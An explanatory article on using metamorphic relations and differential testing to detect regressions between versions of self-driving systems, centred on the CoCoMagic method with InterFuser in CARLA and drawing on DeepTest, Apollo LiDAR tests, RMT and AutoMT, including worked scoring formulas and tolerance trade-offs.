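# Metamorphic relations as a test oracle for regressions between versions of a self-driving system

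## How a relation between two scenarios can stand in for the right answer

Developers of self-driving systems often retrain the neural networks on new road data, adjust the training settings or replace a component. After each change, a tester has to check for regressions, which are situations where the system now drives worse than it did before. With ordinary software, testers do this by rerunning old tests whose correct results are recorded. Driving tests usually have no recorded correct results, and metamorphic relations are one way to test without them. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a system's outputs should relate to each other when its inputs are related in a known way. For example, a car should drive more slowly on a foggy road than on the same road without fog.

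*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoMagic, a method that applies such rules to two versions of a driving system at once. A later revision of the September 2025 paper describes a typical case. Developers take a driving system trained mostly on suburban roads with light traffic and fine-tune it (train it further on narrower data) for a city with dense traffic, frequent stops and complicated junctions. The system before fine-tuning is the reference version, and the system after it is the updated version. The developers wanted the driving to change, so the tester cannot treat every change as a fault.

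### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an observed behaviour is acceptable. A pocket calculator can serve as the oracle for a program that adds up invoices. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, use the name "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour on a given input. Without an automated oracle, a human has to judge the behaviour.

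It is hard to judge whether a self-driving car has driven correctly. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, mention a pedestrian who strays onto the road while another car closes in from behind. If the self-driving car brakes too gently, it hits the pedestrian, and if it brakes too hard, the car behind may run into it. A reasonable driver might choose any of a range of braking levels between those two. Yousefizadeh and colleagues observe that human experts sometimes disagree about the correct manoeuvre in an unfamiliar situation, and that nobody can realistically write every nuance of safe and comfortable driving into fixed rules.

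Some outcomes can be judged without an expert. A simulator can count collisions and red-light offences automatically, and those counts are a useful but coarse oracle. If the reference version finishes its routes without collisions or offences, an updated version that brakes half a second later can also do so, as long as no route puts a pedestrian within the extra stopping distance.

### Checking a relation instead of an answer

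Suppose a program computes sines to 100 significant figures. The tester does not know the correct value of sin 1.234 to that precision, but does know that sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. So the tester runs the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 and compares the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tester knows the program has a fault without knowing the correct value of either sine. The comparison does not show which result is wrong. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the program is correct, since a program that returned 0.5 for every input would also pass.

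The same scheme works for driving. The source scenario might be a street with a pedestrian ahead on a clear day. The tester applies a perturbation, in this case adding fog and changing nothing else, to get a follow-up scenario. The output relation, the part of the metamorphic relation that concerns the outputs, is "speed should fall". The tester runs the system in both scenarios and compares the speeds of the ego vehicle (the car the system controls), without having to decide what the right speed in fog is.

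Unlike the sine relation, sin(π − x) = sin x, which is a theorem, "slow down in fog" is an opinion about good driving. It is generally sound, but a car that was already moving very slowly may have no reason to slow further, and if it keeps its speed, the tester gets a false alarm. A faulty system can also pass, as the program that always returns 0.5 did. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies every relation that requires the steering to stay unchanged.

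### From shortest paths to a working self-driving car

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, introduced the technique for ordinary programs. Testers normally set a test aside once the program has passed it, but Chen and colleagues used passed tests to derive new ones. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is easy to check that the returned path exists, but in a large network it is practically impossible to check that no shorter one does. If all links run both ways, though, the shortest distance from a to c must equal the shortest distance from c to a, and the distances along the two parts of a shortest path must add up to the whole. Chen and colleagues put a mistake in the step that updates distances, and showed that rerunning the program backwards and over the two parts of the path can expose it. They chose these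 relations with that kind of mistake in mind, so from the start the method used knowledge of how such programs tend to fail.

Nearly twenty years later, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to driving with a tool named DeepTest. They tested three neural networks that had placed well in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network computes a steering angle from camera images. They altered real images by adding rain or fog, changing the brightness, or shifting the picture slightly, and expected the steering angle to stay about the same.

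How close is "about the same"? If the tester demands identical angles, false alarms pile up, because a car can safely tolerate small variations. A generous margin lets real faults through. Tian and colleagues settled on this condition for image number i:

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ᵢ is the steering angle in the human label for the original image, θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between the network's angles and the labels on the original images. The tester sets λ, which strongly affects the number of violations. For the foggy images alone, DeepTest reported 9,018 violations at λ = 1 and 2,801 at λ = 10. Because the formula uses human labels, DeepTest, as Tian and colleagues ran it, still needed correct answers, though only for the original images.

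With λ = 5, the tool reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours across the three networks. The researchers checked the reports by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2 per cent, to be false alarms, though they call this check subjective and approximate. Of the reports, 4,112 came from one network, Rambo, in fog. The total counts altered images, so the number of separate faults may be far smaller.

DeepTest tested competition entries, whereas Zhou and Sun tested Baidu's Apollo, software that was driving real cars. They published their work after a fatal collision involving an Uber test car in March 2018. They tested how Apollo finds obstacles in LiDAR data, which are distance measurements from a laser scanner. Apollo first discards every point outside a "region of interest", meaning the drivable road and its junctions. A few stray points outside that region, from dust, an insect or sensor noise, should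 therefore make no difference to what Apollo finds on the road. Zhou and Sun turned this into the relation that Apollo should still find every obstacle it found in the original data after points are added outside the region.

They ran three series of 1,000 recorded frames each, adding 10, 100 or 1,000 randomly placed points to each frame. A frame normally held more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition increased the total by less than 1%.

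| Points added outside the road area | Frames in which Apollo found fewer obstacles, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

In one case, ten points were enough to make a pedestrian on the road disappear from Apollo's output. For convenience, Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles before and after. A frame in which Apollo lost a pedestrian but detected a car that wasn't there would have passed, so the rates, if anything, understate how often the relation failed. It is harder to say how many violations were dangerous, because some of the obstacles that disappeared may have been false detections.

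Zhou and Sun reported the problem on 10 March 2018. Nine days later the Apollo team confirmed it and suggested fine-tuning the models on augmented data (the training data plus altered copies of it). That fix would be another update, so the new version would need to be checked for other changes.

### Running two versions on the same input

Differential testing is the obvious tool for that check. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, describe how engineers at Google use it. The engineers run two versions of the software on the same input and compare the outputs. Compiler developers did something similar in the 1990s, feeding machine-generated programs to several compilers and looking for differences in the results.

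For self-driving systems, the shared input is often sensor data recorded on a drive and played back into the new software. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a new traffic-light detector. If the old detector reported red at some moment in the recording and the new one reports green, the paper counts this as a potential fault. The new detector may have begun to misread red lights or stopped misreading green ones, and the comparison can't distinguish the two. A person can tell which by looking at the image. But when the two versions brake differently for a cyclist, the person faces the oracle problem again, because it is hard to say which response is correct.

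A metamorphic test run only on the updated version cannot show whether the update caused a fault. It can show that the car speeds up when fog comes down, but if the reference version does the same, the fault is real and the update did not cause it.

Combining the techniques closes much of the gap. The table gives four made-up cases for the fog relation, with speeds in km/h.

| Case | Reference version, clear → fog | Updated version, clear → fog | Combined result |
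| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New fault | 40 → 32 | 40 → 46 | Possible regression |
| Old fault | 40 → 46 | 40 → 46 | No alarm |
| Repair | 40 → 46 | 40 → 32 | Possible improvement |
| Faster everywhere | 40 → 32 | 60 → 48 | No alarm |

Comparing only the two versions' speeds in fog would flag the new fault, the repair and the faster car alike. Checking only the relation, on the updated version, would flag both the new fault and the old one. Only the two checks together identify the new fault as a change for the worse.

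If the faster car's 60 km/h is too fast for that street, the update has introduced a regression that the test misses, because both versions slow down in fog as they should. The test can also raise false alarms. An updated version with better perception in fog might reasonably slow down less than its predecessor, and the test would flag this as a regression.

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose an output relation and build a test pair, which is a source scenario together with its perturbation.
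2. Run both versions on both scenarios, four runs in all.
3. Compute each version's violation extent, a number for how far it departs from the output relation.
4. Take the gap between the two numbers, the violation difference.
5. Raise an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold, and examine the case before deciding about the update.

In the first version of their paper, Yousefizadeh and colleagues take eleven relations from earlier research and use an evolutionary search to find the test pairs. The search directly targets the violation difference. They explain in their revision that testing each version of the driving system separately may turn up severe violations in both, but does not steer the search towards situations in which the violation has changed.

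### The simulator and the system under test

The procedure requires two scenes that are identical except for one chosen change, which public roads don't provide. Replayed recordings help little, because the recorded traffic doesn't react to what the new version does. The CoCoMagic study uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2017. CARLA sends simulated sensor readings to the driving software and receives steering, throttle and brake commands. Separate commands change the weather, the light, the density of cars and pedestrians, or the car's sensors. The release described by Dosovitskiy and colleagues had 18 combinations of weather and lighting. CARLA also supplies the car's exact position and speed, which testers need to check a relation, and it allows scenes too dangerous to stage in reality, such as a child running into the road.

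InterFuser drives in these scenes, and Yousefizadeh and colleagues compare the original with a retrained version. They class it as an end-to-end system. The older design is a chain of modules in which one detects objects, another predicts where they will go, and another plans a path. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), this modular design makes debugging simpler and lets developers replace one part at a time. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) defines end-to-end driving as treating the entire path from sensor readings to driving commands as a single learning task. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists the difficulty of interpreting such systems among their main problems. The traffic-light comparison works because a modular system has a separate detector whose output the tester can read. Without such a detector, the tester may have only the driving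 itself to compare, which a relation about speed or steering can do.

InterFuser is only partly a black box, because it outputs some of what it perceives as well as where to drive. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer*. It uses a transformer, a neural network that can relate every part of its input to every other part, to combine images from three cameras with LiDAR data. It predicts ten waypoints for the car to steer towards, a map of nearby objects, and the state of traffic lights and stop signs. They trained it on 410 hours of driving by a rule-based expert program that could use information inside CARLA that a real car would lack. At the time, InterFuser ranked first on CARLA's public leaderboard, where the main score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with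 every collision or traffic offence.

Shao and colleagues hand-designed a safety controller that sits between the network and the car. It uses the object map to work out how far the car can safely travel, limits the speed accordingly, and makes an emergency stop if the network detects a light that is not green. The speed a tester observes in CARLA therefore depends on both the learned network and the controller's fixed rules. If the controller is already holding the car back for another reason, a retrained network could misjudge the distance to a pedestrian without changing the speed, and a test that compares speeds would miss the fault.

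## Choosing relations and building the test pairs

A computer can check a rule such as "slow down in fog" only after a tester specifies which two scenarios to compare, what to measure in them and which way the measurement should change. The tester makes these choices before running either version of the driving system, so a mistake here affects every later step.

### The two halves of a relation

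Yousefizadeh and colleagues split a metamorphic relation into an input relation, which describes how two scenarios differ, and an output relation, which describes how the system's behaviour in them should compare. They write the input relation as *ir* and the output relation as *or*. With x₁ for the source scenario, x₂ for the follow-up scenario and f for the driving system, the whole relation is:

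*ir*(x₁, x₂) → *or*(f(x₁), f(x₂))

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true too". For the fog relation, the left side is "x₂ is the same as x₁ except for added fog" and the right side is "the car drives more slowly in x₂ than in x₁". The relation is violated only when the left side is true and the right side is false. If the source scenario was already foggy, the left side is false, so the formula holds whatever the car does. Such a pair can't reveal a fault, and counting it as a pass overstates how well the system performed.

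CoCoMagic can handle three types of output relation. In the table, the margin is a number that the tester sets.

| Type | What must hold | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decrease | The output in the follow-up scenario is lower by at least the margin | Speed, when a pedestrian steps out |
| Increase | The output in the follow-up scenario is higher by at least the margin | Distance to the car in front, when rain begins |
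| No change | The two outputs differ by no more than the margin | Steering angle, when a parked car on the far side disappears |

*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022), a study of simulated drones, uses a wider definition that lets a relation cover any number of inputs. The definition is also stricter, because a relation must be a "necessary property", meaning one that follows logically from the algorithm, so a correct program cannot break it. The sine relation meets that standard, but most relations about driving don't.

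### What makes a relation usable

In their revision, Yousefizadeh and colleagues recommend relations that link exactly two scenarios, that the simulator can carry out, and that produce a measurable result. Each requirement excludes some relations that a tester might want to use.

The limit of two scenarios excludes a rule that compares three images. The rule comes from RMT, an older framework for testing neural networks that predict a speed or steering angle from a single road image (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020, *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*). Under this rule, the car should slow down when a pedestrian appears at the roadside, and slow down more when the pedestrian is closer. One of the networks tested, VGG16, broke a simpler pedestrian rule in 8.65% of cases and the three-image rule in 34.33%, though the two sets of images weren't identical. A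 tester restricted to pairs could check part of the three-image rule by using the distant pedestrian as the source scenario and the nearby one as the follow-up.

The simulator's limits cost CoCoMagic another RMT rule, that steering should stay the same when trees replace the buildings along the road. CARLA's maps are fixed, so Yousefizadeh and colleagues could not make the swap. RMT made it with an image generator. VGG16 then changed its steering by more than the permitted margin in 42.38% of 604 images, while a network named Epoch did so in 1.49% and one named ResNet101 in none. VGG16 had apparently learned to steer partly by the buildings. (The image generator may share the blame, since people rated these pictures the least realistic of RMT's set.)

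Yousefizadeh and colleagues give "drive more cautiously" as an example of a relation that isn't measurable. The tester has to replace it with a quantity such as speed, braking intensity or the smallest distance to an obstacle, and the choice can decide the result. For example, a car that keeps its speed but moves over to leave a pedestrian two metres of room would pass a test based on distance but fail one based on speed.

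A relation can meet all three requirements and still be wrong about good driving.

### The eleven relations in CoCoMagic

These are the relations as the revised version of the CoCoMagic paper lists them, in shortened wording.

| No. | Alteration to the source scenario | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A pedestrian appears at the roadside | Lower speed |
| 2 | Day changes to night | Lower speed |
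| 3 | A vehicle appears in front of the ego vehicle | Lower speed |
| 4 | A pedestrian appears in front of the ego vehicle | Lower speed |
| 5 | Sunny weather changes to rain | Lower speed |
| 6 | The ego vehicle's speed changes | Same steering |
| 7 | The ego vehicle's size changes | Same steering |
| 8 | The obstacle's size changes | Same steering |
| 9 | The ego vehicle's position changes | Same steering |
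| 10 | The obstacle's speed changes | Same steering |
| 11 | More road users appear | Same steering |

All six steering relations require that the ego vehicle has detected an obstacle and is trying to avoid hitting it. On an empty road there is no obstacle to enlarge or speed up, so the test would be meaningless. Yousefizadeh and colleagues report that they made sure their source scenarios met the preconditions. RMT used similar safeguards. It checked whether something already stood in the chosen spot before adding a vehicle to an image, and it discarded night and rain images that barely differed from the originals, which were probably already dark or wet.

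CoCoMagic runs separate searches for the speed relations and the steering relations. Its evolutionary search keeps and varies the test pairs with the largest violation differences, and a mixed search would have no obvious way to rank a difference in kilometres per hour against one in degrees. Grouping also lets the search combine several alterations in one follow-up scenario, since all the alterations in a group lead to the same expectation.

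### Building a test pair

CoCoMagic stores a scenario as a list of numbers for the ego vehicle's model, position, direction and speed, the waypoints of its route, general settings such as weather and brightness, the position and type of every other object, and the speed of those that move. Each number has a permitted range, which the tester can adjust.

The perturbation is a chain of alterations with one slot for each input relation in the group. Slots may be empty, but at least one must contain a change. The five speed relations therefore allow 31 combinations of filled and empty slots, not counting the values the search sets, such as a pedestrian's position or the intensity of the rain.

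The revision illustrates this with an intersection. The pair comes together as follows:

1. The source scenario has the ego vehicle approach and cross an intersection in clear weather, with nobody in its way.
2. The output relation is "speed should fall", so all five alterations from the speed group are available.
3. One alteration puts a pedestrian on the crosswalk ahead of the ego vehicle (relation 4).
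4. Another changes the weather from clear to rainy (relation 5).
5. The other slots stay empty. It remains daytime, no vehicle appears in front, and nobody stands at the roadside.
6. CARLA loads the result as the follow-up scenario, with the ego vehicle's starting point and route unchanged.

The test pair consists of the clear intersection and the two alterations. Both versions of InterFuser then drive both scenarios. In this case, the original stopped for the pedestrian, but the retrained version drove on.

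Some combinations produce scenarios that can't run. For instance, if an alteration places a pedestrian inside a parked car, CARLA stops immediately. CoCoMagic discards such pairs and doesn't count them against its simulation budget, although the failed attempts still take time.

Chaining alterations can hide a version's failure to respond to one of them. Suppose a version at the intersection brakes properly for the pedestrian but doesn't adjust for rain. Its speed still falls, so it satisfies the relation. When a version does fail, the tester can't tell from that pair alone which alteration it mishandled. Testing the rain and the pedestrian separately would solve both problems but require more simulations.

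### Where the relations come from

Two of CoCoMagic's speed relations, the roadside pedestrian and the change to night, come from RMT, and the other three come from a related framework by some of the same researchers.

RMT's users write rules in plain English, in the form "if this happens, then the car should do that". Deng and colleagues based three of their seven rules on official driving guides. The German guide, for example, tells drivers to go more slowly at night because they can't see as far and have less time to stop for a hazard. The researchers made up the other four, including the one about trees and buildings. A language parser turns each rule into an alteration and a formula. If a rule says that the car should lose at least 30% of its speed when a pedestrian "appears" beside the road, the parser matches "appears" to the operation "add" and produces the condition (v₁ − v₂) / v₁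 ≥ 30%, where v₁ is the predicted speed for the original image and v₂ the predicted speed for the altered one.

The New South Wales handbook advises drivers to slow down and prepare to stop for potential hazards, such as pedestrians close to the road. RMT's version of this advice keeps the pedestrian and the slowing down but drops the idea of a hazard, so it also applies to someone walking away from the road.

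The six steering relations come from Iqbal's doctoral thesis, *Metamorphic Relations for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems and Simulation Platforms* (2024). Iqbal built relations around existing test standards, including those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, and applied them to driver-assistance systems inside three commercial and open-source simulators. The tests found previously unknown faults in both the assistance software and the simulators, and the vendors confirmed them. InterFuser is a different kind of system from the ones Iqbal tested.

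Writing relations by hand is slow, and Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, gave the job to large language models. They picked out 38 traffic rules from German rulebooks and 72 from Californian ones. A language model also drew up a vocabulary of road types, alterations and expected behaviours, which two experts on driving systems then cleaned up. From there, AutoMT works in four stages:

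1. Three language models (ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B) each rewrite a traffic rule as a sentence of the form "given this road, when this changes, then the car should do this", using only the fixed vocabulary.
2. ChatGPT-4o answers three yes-or-no questions about each candidate: whether the traffic rule mentions all its parts, whether the candidate agrees with the rule, and whether its parts fit together. Each "no" counts against the candidate, and AutoMT keeps the one with the fewest.
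3. The chosen relations go into a searchable database.
4. For each recorded driving scene, a model that can interpret images describes the road, weather and surroundings. AutoMT then looks up a relation that suits the scene, preferring one it has used less often, and edits the images to match.

Three experts in metamorphic testing then rated whether each relation matched its traffic rule. They agreed or strongly agreed in 93.3% of ratings for Germany and 94.4% for California. Their ratings for California were almost unanimous, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.941 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For Germany, kappa was only 0.421, and 5.6% of the ratings were "strongly disagree". Liang and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar signs and translation problems caused the disagreement. The experts checked each relation against the text of its rule, which is an easier test than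 whether a good driver would always behave that way.

The fixed vocabulary seems to matter a good deal. When ChatGPT-4o wrote relations from the traffic rules without it, only 31.52% of the German follow-up cases and 19.64% of the Californian ones passed the researchers' validity checks. With AutoMT, the figures were 40.74% and 47.90%. The unguided model tended to specify more detail than the image-editing tools could render, such as a residential street with parked vehicles on both sides. Nine hand-written relations from earlier work did better than AutoMT in Germany (50.41%) but worse in California (38.80%). AutoMT's main advantage was the variety of its valid cases, which covered 46 different alterations. These included a dust storm and a school bus with its hazard lights on, which a tester writing rules by hand might well not think of.

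*META²V2V* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses relations that don't need a traffic code. It tests groups of self-driving vehicles that send each other information about their surroundings, and it corrupts the messages in four ways. Its soundness relations state that the vehicles should perform better with perfect information than with corrupted information, and its robustness relations state that corruption shouldn't make performance too much worse. Its search found 733.3% more soundness violations and 133.0% more robustness violations than random testing did.

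Worse information could produce better driving by luck, for example if a garbled message made a car hang back and so miss a collision. A soundness violation might therefore mean that the system uses good information poorly, or it might be due to chance. The robustness relations require a decision about how much is "too much", which can't be derived by reasoning about information.

### Must a crawling car slow down at night?

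The German guide advises driving more slowly at night because a driver may not be able to stop within the distance they can see. Suppose the headlights reveal hazards 50 metres ahead, the car takes one second to react, and it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. From 80 km/h it needs about 72 metres to stop, so it should slow down. From 10 km/h it needs less than 4 metres, so darkness is no reason to go slower still. With these numbers, the car only needs to slow down if it is travelling faster than about 65 km/h, although that threshold would be lower if someone in dark clothing became visible much later than 50 metres, as might happen.

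The guide was also written for human drivers, who rely on their eyes. InterFuser uses both cameras and LiDAR, which supplies its own light. How much InterFuser should slow down at night depends on how much it relies on its cameras, and the relation doesn't account for this.

If the reference version slows from 9 to 8 km/h at night and the updated version stays at 9 (again, invented numbers), only the updated version breaks the relation. The tester sees an apparent regression even though both versions are driving safely. A minimum-speed precondition on the source scenario would remove most such cases.

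The experts who rated AutoMT's relations found the same problem. One relation required the car to slow down when a 50 km/h speed-limit sign appears, which makes no sense if the car is already below 50. Another required it to keep its current speed when a green light appears, which would leave a stopped car at the junction. Liang and colleagues reply that AutoMT's database search avoids this by choosing only scenes in which the car is above the limit or already moving. That is the right kind of fix, but it doesn't seem to catch every case, since about 10% of the German follow-up cases still failed the check on whether a relation was logically consistent. The researchers attribute these failures to relations that are valid only under certain conditions.

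### Should the steering stay the same in another lane?

Relation 9 looks weaker than the night relation. Yousefizadeh and colleagues mention that a tester can change the ego vehicle's position by starting it in a different lane. If a van has broken down in the left lane of a straight road, a car that starts behind it has to steer around it or brake, while a car that starts in the right lane can drive straight past. Good driving then requires different steering in the two scenarios, but this difference counts as a violation of the relation.

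In a comparison of two versions, the relation can make a dangerous new fault look like an improvement. Suppose both versions steer 8 degrees to get around the van when they start behind it. When they start in the right lane, the reference version correctly drives straight on, while the updated version swerves by 8 degrees for no reason. The updated version passes because its steering is the same in both scenarios, and the reference version fails because its steering changed. The numbers are invented, but the example satisfies the relation's precondition, because the car in the source scenario has detected the van and is avoiding it.

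The relation about the obstacle's size has a similar weakness, since a wider obstacle can require a wider detour. The relations may have these weaknesses because they started out in tests of driver-assistance systems. A system designed to brake in its lane should steer the same way whatever the obstacle's size, but InterFuser can steer around obstacles.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues accept that inaccurate relations could distort their results. They chose relations that earlier studies had already used, ran a pilot experiment, looked into unexpected results and adjusted the parameters. Adjusting the parameters helps when a relation is broadly right but its margin is the wrong size. A wider margin can allow for the small difference in steering between two lanes of a bend, but one wide enough to allow the detour around the van would also allow a pointless swerve. In their revision, they nevertheless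 describe a violation as confirming a safety-relevant problem, which is too strong for the steering relations and for the night relation at low speeds.

### Too strict and too loose

Even a sensible relation can be set at the wrong level. Deng and colleagues added a roadside pedestrian to 532 images and checked the same predictions against two versions of the relation. The table shows how often each network violated each version.

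| Network | "Slow down" | "Slow down at least 30%" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch | 55.26% | 97.93% |
| VGG16 | 8.65% | 95.68% |
| ResNet101 | 12.78% | 95.86% |

Under the looser rule, a car that slows from 50 km/h to 49.9 passes. Such small reductions were common. When the required reduction was 10%, ResNet101's violation rate was already 88.91%, so in about three-quarters of the images it had slowed down, but by less than 10%. The stricter rule fails nearly everything, including a car that slows by 28% for a pedestrian standing safely on the pavement. The handbook gives no percentage, so neither column can be read as a count of faults.

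The stricter rule also makes the networks hard to tell apart. Epoch and VGG16 differ by almost 47 percentage points under "slow down" but by only about 2 under "at least 30%". This is a serious problem for regression testing, because two versions that both fail almost every test look equally bad even if one has become much worse. Measuring how far each version falls short, instead of only counting failures, recovers some of the difference.

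Adigun and colleagues loosened one of their drone relations after a false alarm. Two drones flew their routes in both directions, and the flight times had to match to within 3 seconds. On one run, a drone took a few seconds to detect that it had reached its destination, and the times differed by about 7 seconds. They attributed the delay to an overloaded computer and raised the margin to 10 seconds, after which the relation never failed again. But a real fault that delayed a drone by 7 seconds would now go undetected.

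AutoMT's red-light relation is too loose, and no margin can fix it. The traffic rule requires drivers to stop before the crosswalk or intersection, but the language models turned this into "the ego-vehicle should slow down". A car that brakes from 50 to 30 km/h and drives through the red light satisfies the relation. A tester could require the car to stop before the line, but that is an ordinary rule about a single scenario, so checking it doesn't require a source scenario.

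## Scoring how far one version breaks a relation

A pass/fail check that requires a 30% fall in speed gives the same "fail" to a car that slows by 28% and a car that speeds up. CoCoMagic therefore replaces the check with a number, the violation extent, which measures how far a version breaks the relation. The evolutionary search for test pairs also needs this number, because two "fail" results don't show which failure is worse.

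### The violation extent

Yousefizadeh and colleagues define the violation extent as:

E = D(V(s), V(q(s)))

Here s is the source scenario, q is the perturbation, and q(s) is the follow-up scenario produced by applying q to s. V is one version of the driving system, and V(s) and V(q(s)) are the records of how it drove in the source and follow-up scenarios. Each record lists measurements taken at regular intervals, such as the car's speed ten times a second. D compares the two records and returns a single number for how far they depart from the output relation. A score above zero is a violation, and a higher score is a bigger one. The same version drives both scenarios, so E describes only that version.

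Each type of output relation needs its own D. For a "no change" relation, the revised CoCoMagic paper uses the average gap between the two records, minus a tolerance:

D = (1/n) · Σ |bᵢ − aᵢ| − φ

The two records have n pairs of matched points. In pair i, aᵢ is the measurement from the source scenario and bᵢ is the one from the follow-up. The tolerance, φ, is the average gap the tester will accept. If the steering differs by 3 degrees on average and the tolerance is 1 degree, the score is 2.

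The first version of the paper (September 2025) suggested averaging the squared gaps instead, with no tolerance. Any nonzero gap makes that average positive, so even a trivial difference counts as a violation. Squaring also gives large gaps more weight. Suppose one follow-up run is off by 1 m/s at all 100 points, and another is off by 8 m/s at five points and correct at the other 95. The average gap is 1 m/s for the first run and 0.4 m/s for the second, so the revised formula ranks the first as worse. The average squared gaps are 1 and 3.2, so the original formula ranks the second as worse.

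### Scoring "speed should fall"

The revised paper describes this relation only in words, so the formula below is a reconstruction from that description.

D = (1/n) · Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ + φ)

In this formula, φ is the required fall in speed. Suppose φ is 2 m/s and the car drives at a steady 10 m/s in the source scenario. A follow-up speed of 7 m/s gives 7 − 10 + 2 = −1, so the car passes with 1 m/s to spare. At 9 m/s the score is 1, and at 12 m/s it is 4.

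The reconstruction agrees with a formula for CoCoMEGA, the single-version tool that CoCoMagic builds on. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) published the formula in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*. They also give a percentage form, in which each pair of points scores bᵢ − (1 − θ)aᵢ, and their experiments required speed to fall by at least 20% (θ = 0.2).

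The choice between the two forms matters when the car is stationary. If it waits at a red light in both scenarios, the fixed amount adds 2 m/s to the total at every such point, even though a stationary car can't slow down. A long enough red light could therefore produce a violation by itself. The percentage form adds nothing at these points because both speeds are zero.

With the percentage form, a car that ignores the perturbation and keeps its speed scores 20% of that speed, so the same mistake scores 1 at 5 m/s and 4 at 20 m/s. In the intersection example in the revised CoCoMagic paper, the retrained InterFuser kept its speed towards a pedestrian on the crosswalk and received a violation extent of 1.14. The percentage form may help explain that number, because a car holding about 5.7 m/s (21 km/h) would score 1.14 if CoCoMagic kept the 20% rule and measured speed in metres per second.

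### Matching the two records

All these formulas need a rule for pairing the points in one record with those in the other. The simplest rule pairs measurements in time order, the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on. If one run takes longer than the other, its last measurements have no partners. The tester then has to drop them and can't score what the car did at the end of that run.

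Matching the two scenarios by clock time also makes a delay show up as a difference in speed. In this invented example, the car stops and drives off again in each scenario, but does both one second later in the follow-up.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source speed (m/s) | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Follow-up speed (m/s) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

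The speeds differ by 4 m/s in four of the eight seconds, so the average gap is 2 m/s. With a tolerance of 0.5 m/s, the score is 1.5 and the car has violated the "same speed" relation.

CoCoMEGA avoids this with dynamic time warping, which can pair one point with several points in the other record. It looks for the pairing with the smallest total of squared differences. The two starts must be paired with each other, as must the two ends, the pairs must stay in time order, and no point may shift further than a set limit, the warping window. (The revised CoCoMagic paper allows either this kind of alignment or matching by the clock.) In the example, the method can pair second 2 of the source with both second 2 and second 3 of the follow-up. Everything after that lines up, so the gap falls to zero and the score falls to −0.5.

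Whether that is right depends on why the car stopped. At a traffic light, the delay may not matter. If a pedestrian was crossing, it matters because the car travelled 8 metres further before it stopped, and the alignment has hidden it. The warping window is another tolerance, measured in seconds instead of metres per second.

Alignment can also cause false alarms. Suppose the relation requires a 20% fall in speed. In the source scenario, the car drives at 8 m/s for four seconds and is stationary at a red light by the fifth. In the follow-up, a pedestrian steps out and the car is stationary from the second measurement onwards. Matching measurements by clock time gives a score of −3.52, a clear pass. Unlimited time warping pairs moving points with moving points and stationary points with stationary points. This hides the early stop and raises the score to +0.8, a violation, even though the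 car slowed as the relation requires. If the window allows a shift of only one second, the score is −1.6 and the car passes again.

The two runs normally follow the same route, so a tester could also compare their speeds at the same points on the road. A late stop would then show up as a higher speed just before the crossing. This works less well for the steering relations, because some of them start the car in a different place.

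### Choosing the tolerance

Widening a tolerance reduces false alarms but lets more faults go undetected. Yousefizadeh and colleagues set the steering tolerance in CoCoMEGA to one degree, and they expect domain experts to choose such limits in practice.

DeepTest is an early example of how much the error threshold matters. The largest squared error it allows on an altered image is λ times the network's average squared error on the original images, where λ is adjustable. Tian and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 10. The row for simple changes uses one fixed setting of a separate filter.

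| Alteration | Reports at λ = 1 | Reports at λ = 5 | Reports at λ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple changes, such as blur or brightness | 23,391 | 330 | 3 |
| Rain | 6,133 | 741 | 63 |
| Fog | 9,018 | 4,448 | 2,801 |

Most of the reports for simple changes were evidently close to the threshold, since they disappear when the tolerance widens. Many foggy images caused much larger deviations in the networks' output. A tester who raised λ to 10 to reduce false alarms would still have thousands of reports about fog, but only 63 about rain and 3 about simple changes. The hand check that found 130 false alarms covered only the reports at λ = 5. It did not count the real faults among the thousands of cases that λ = 1 would have added, so it measured false alarms but not misses.

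At λ = 5, the steering angle from the Chauffeur network could differ from the human label by about 14 degrees before DeepTest reported a violation. Tian and colleagues list an average squared error of 0.06 for Chauffeur, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so the limit is √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55. Epoch was less accurate, with an error of 0.10, so its limit was higher, at almost 18 degrees.

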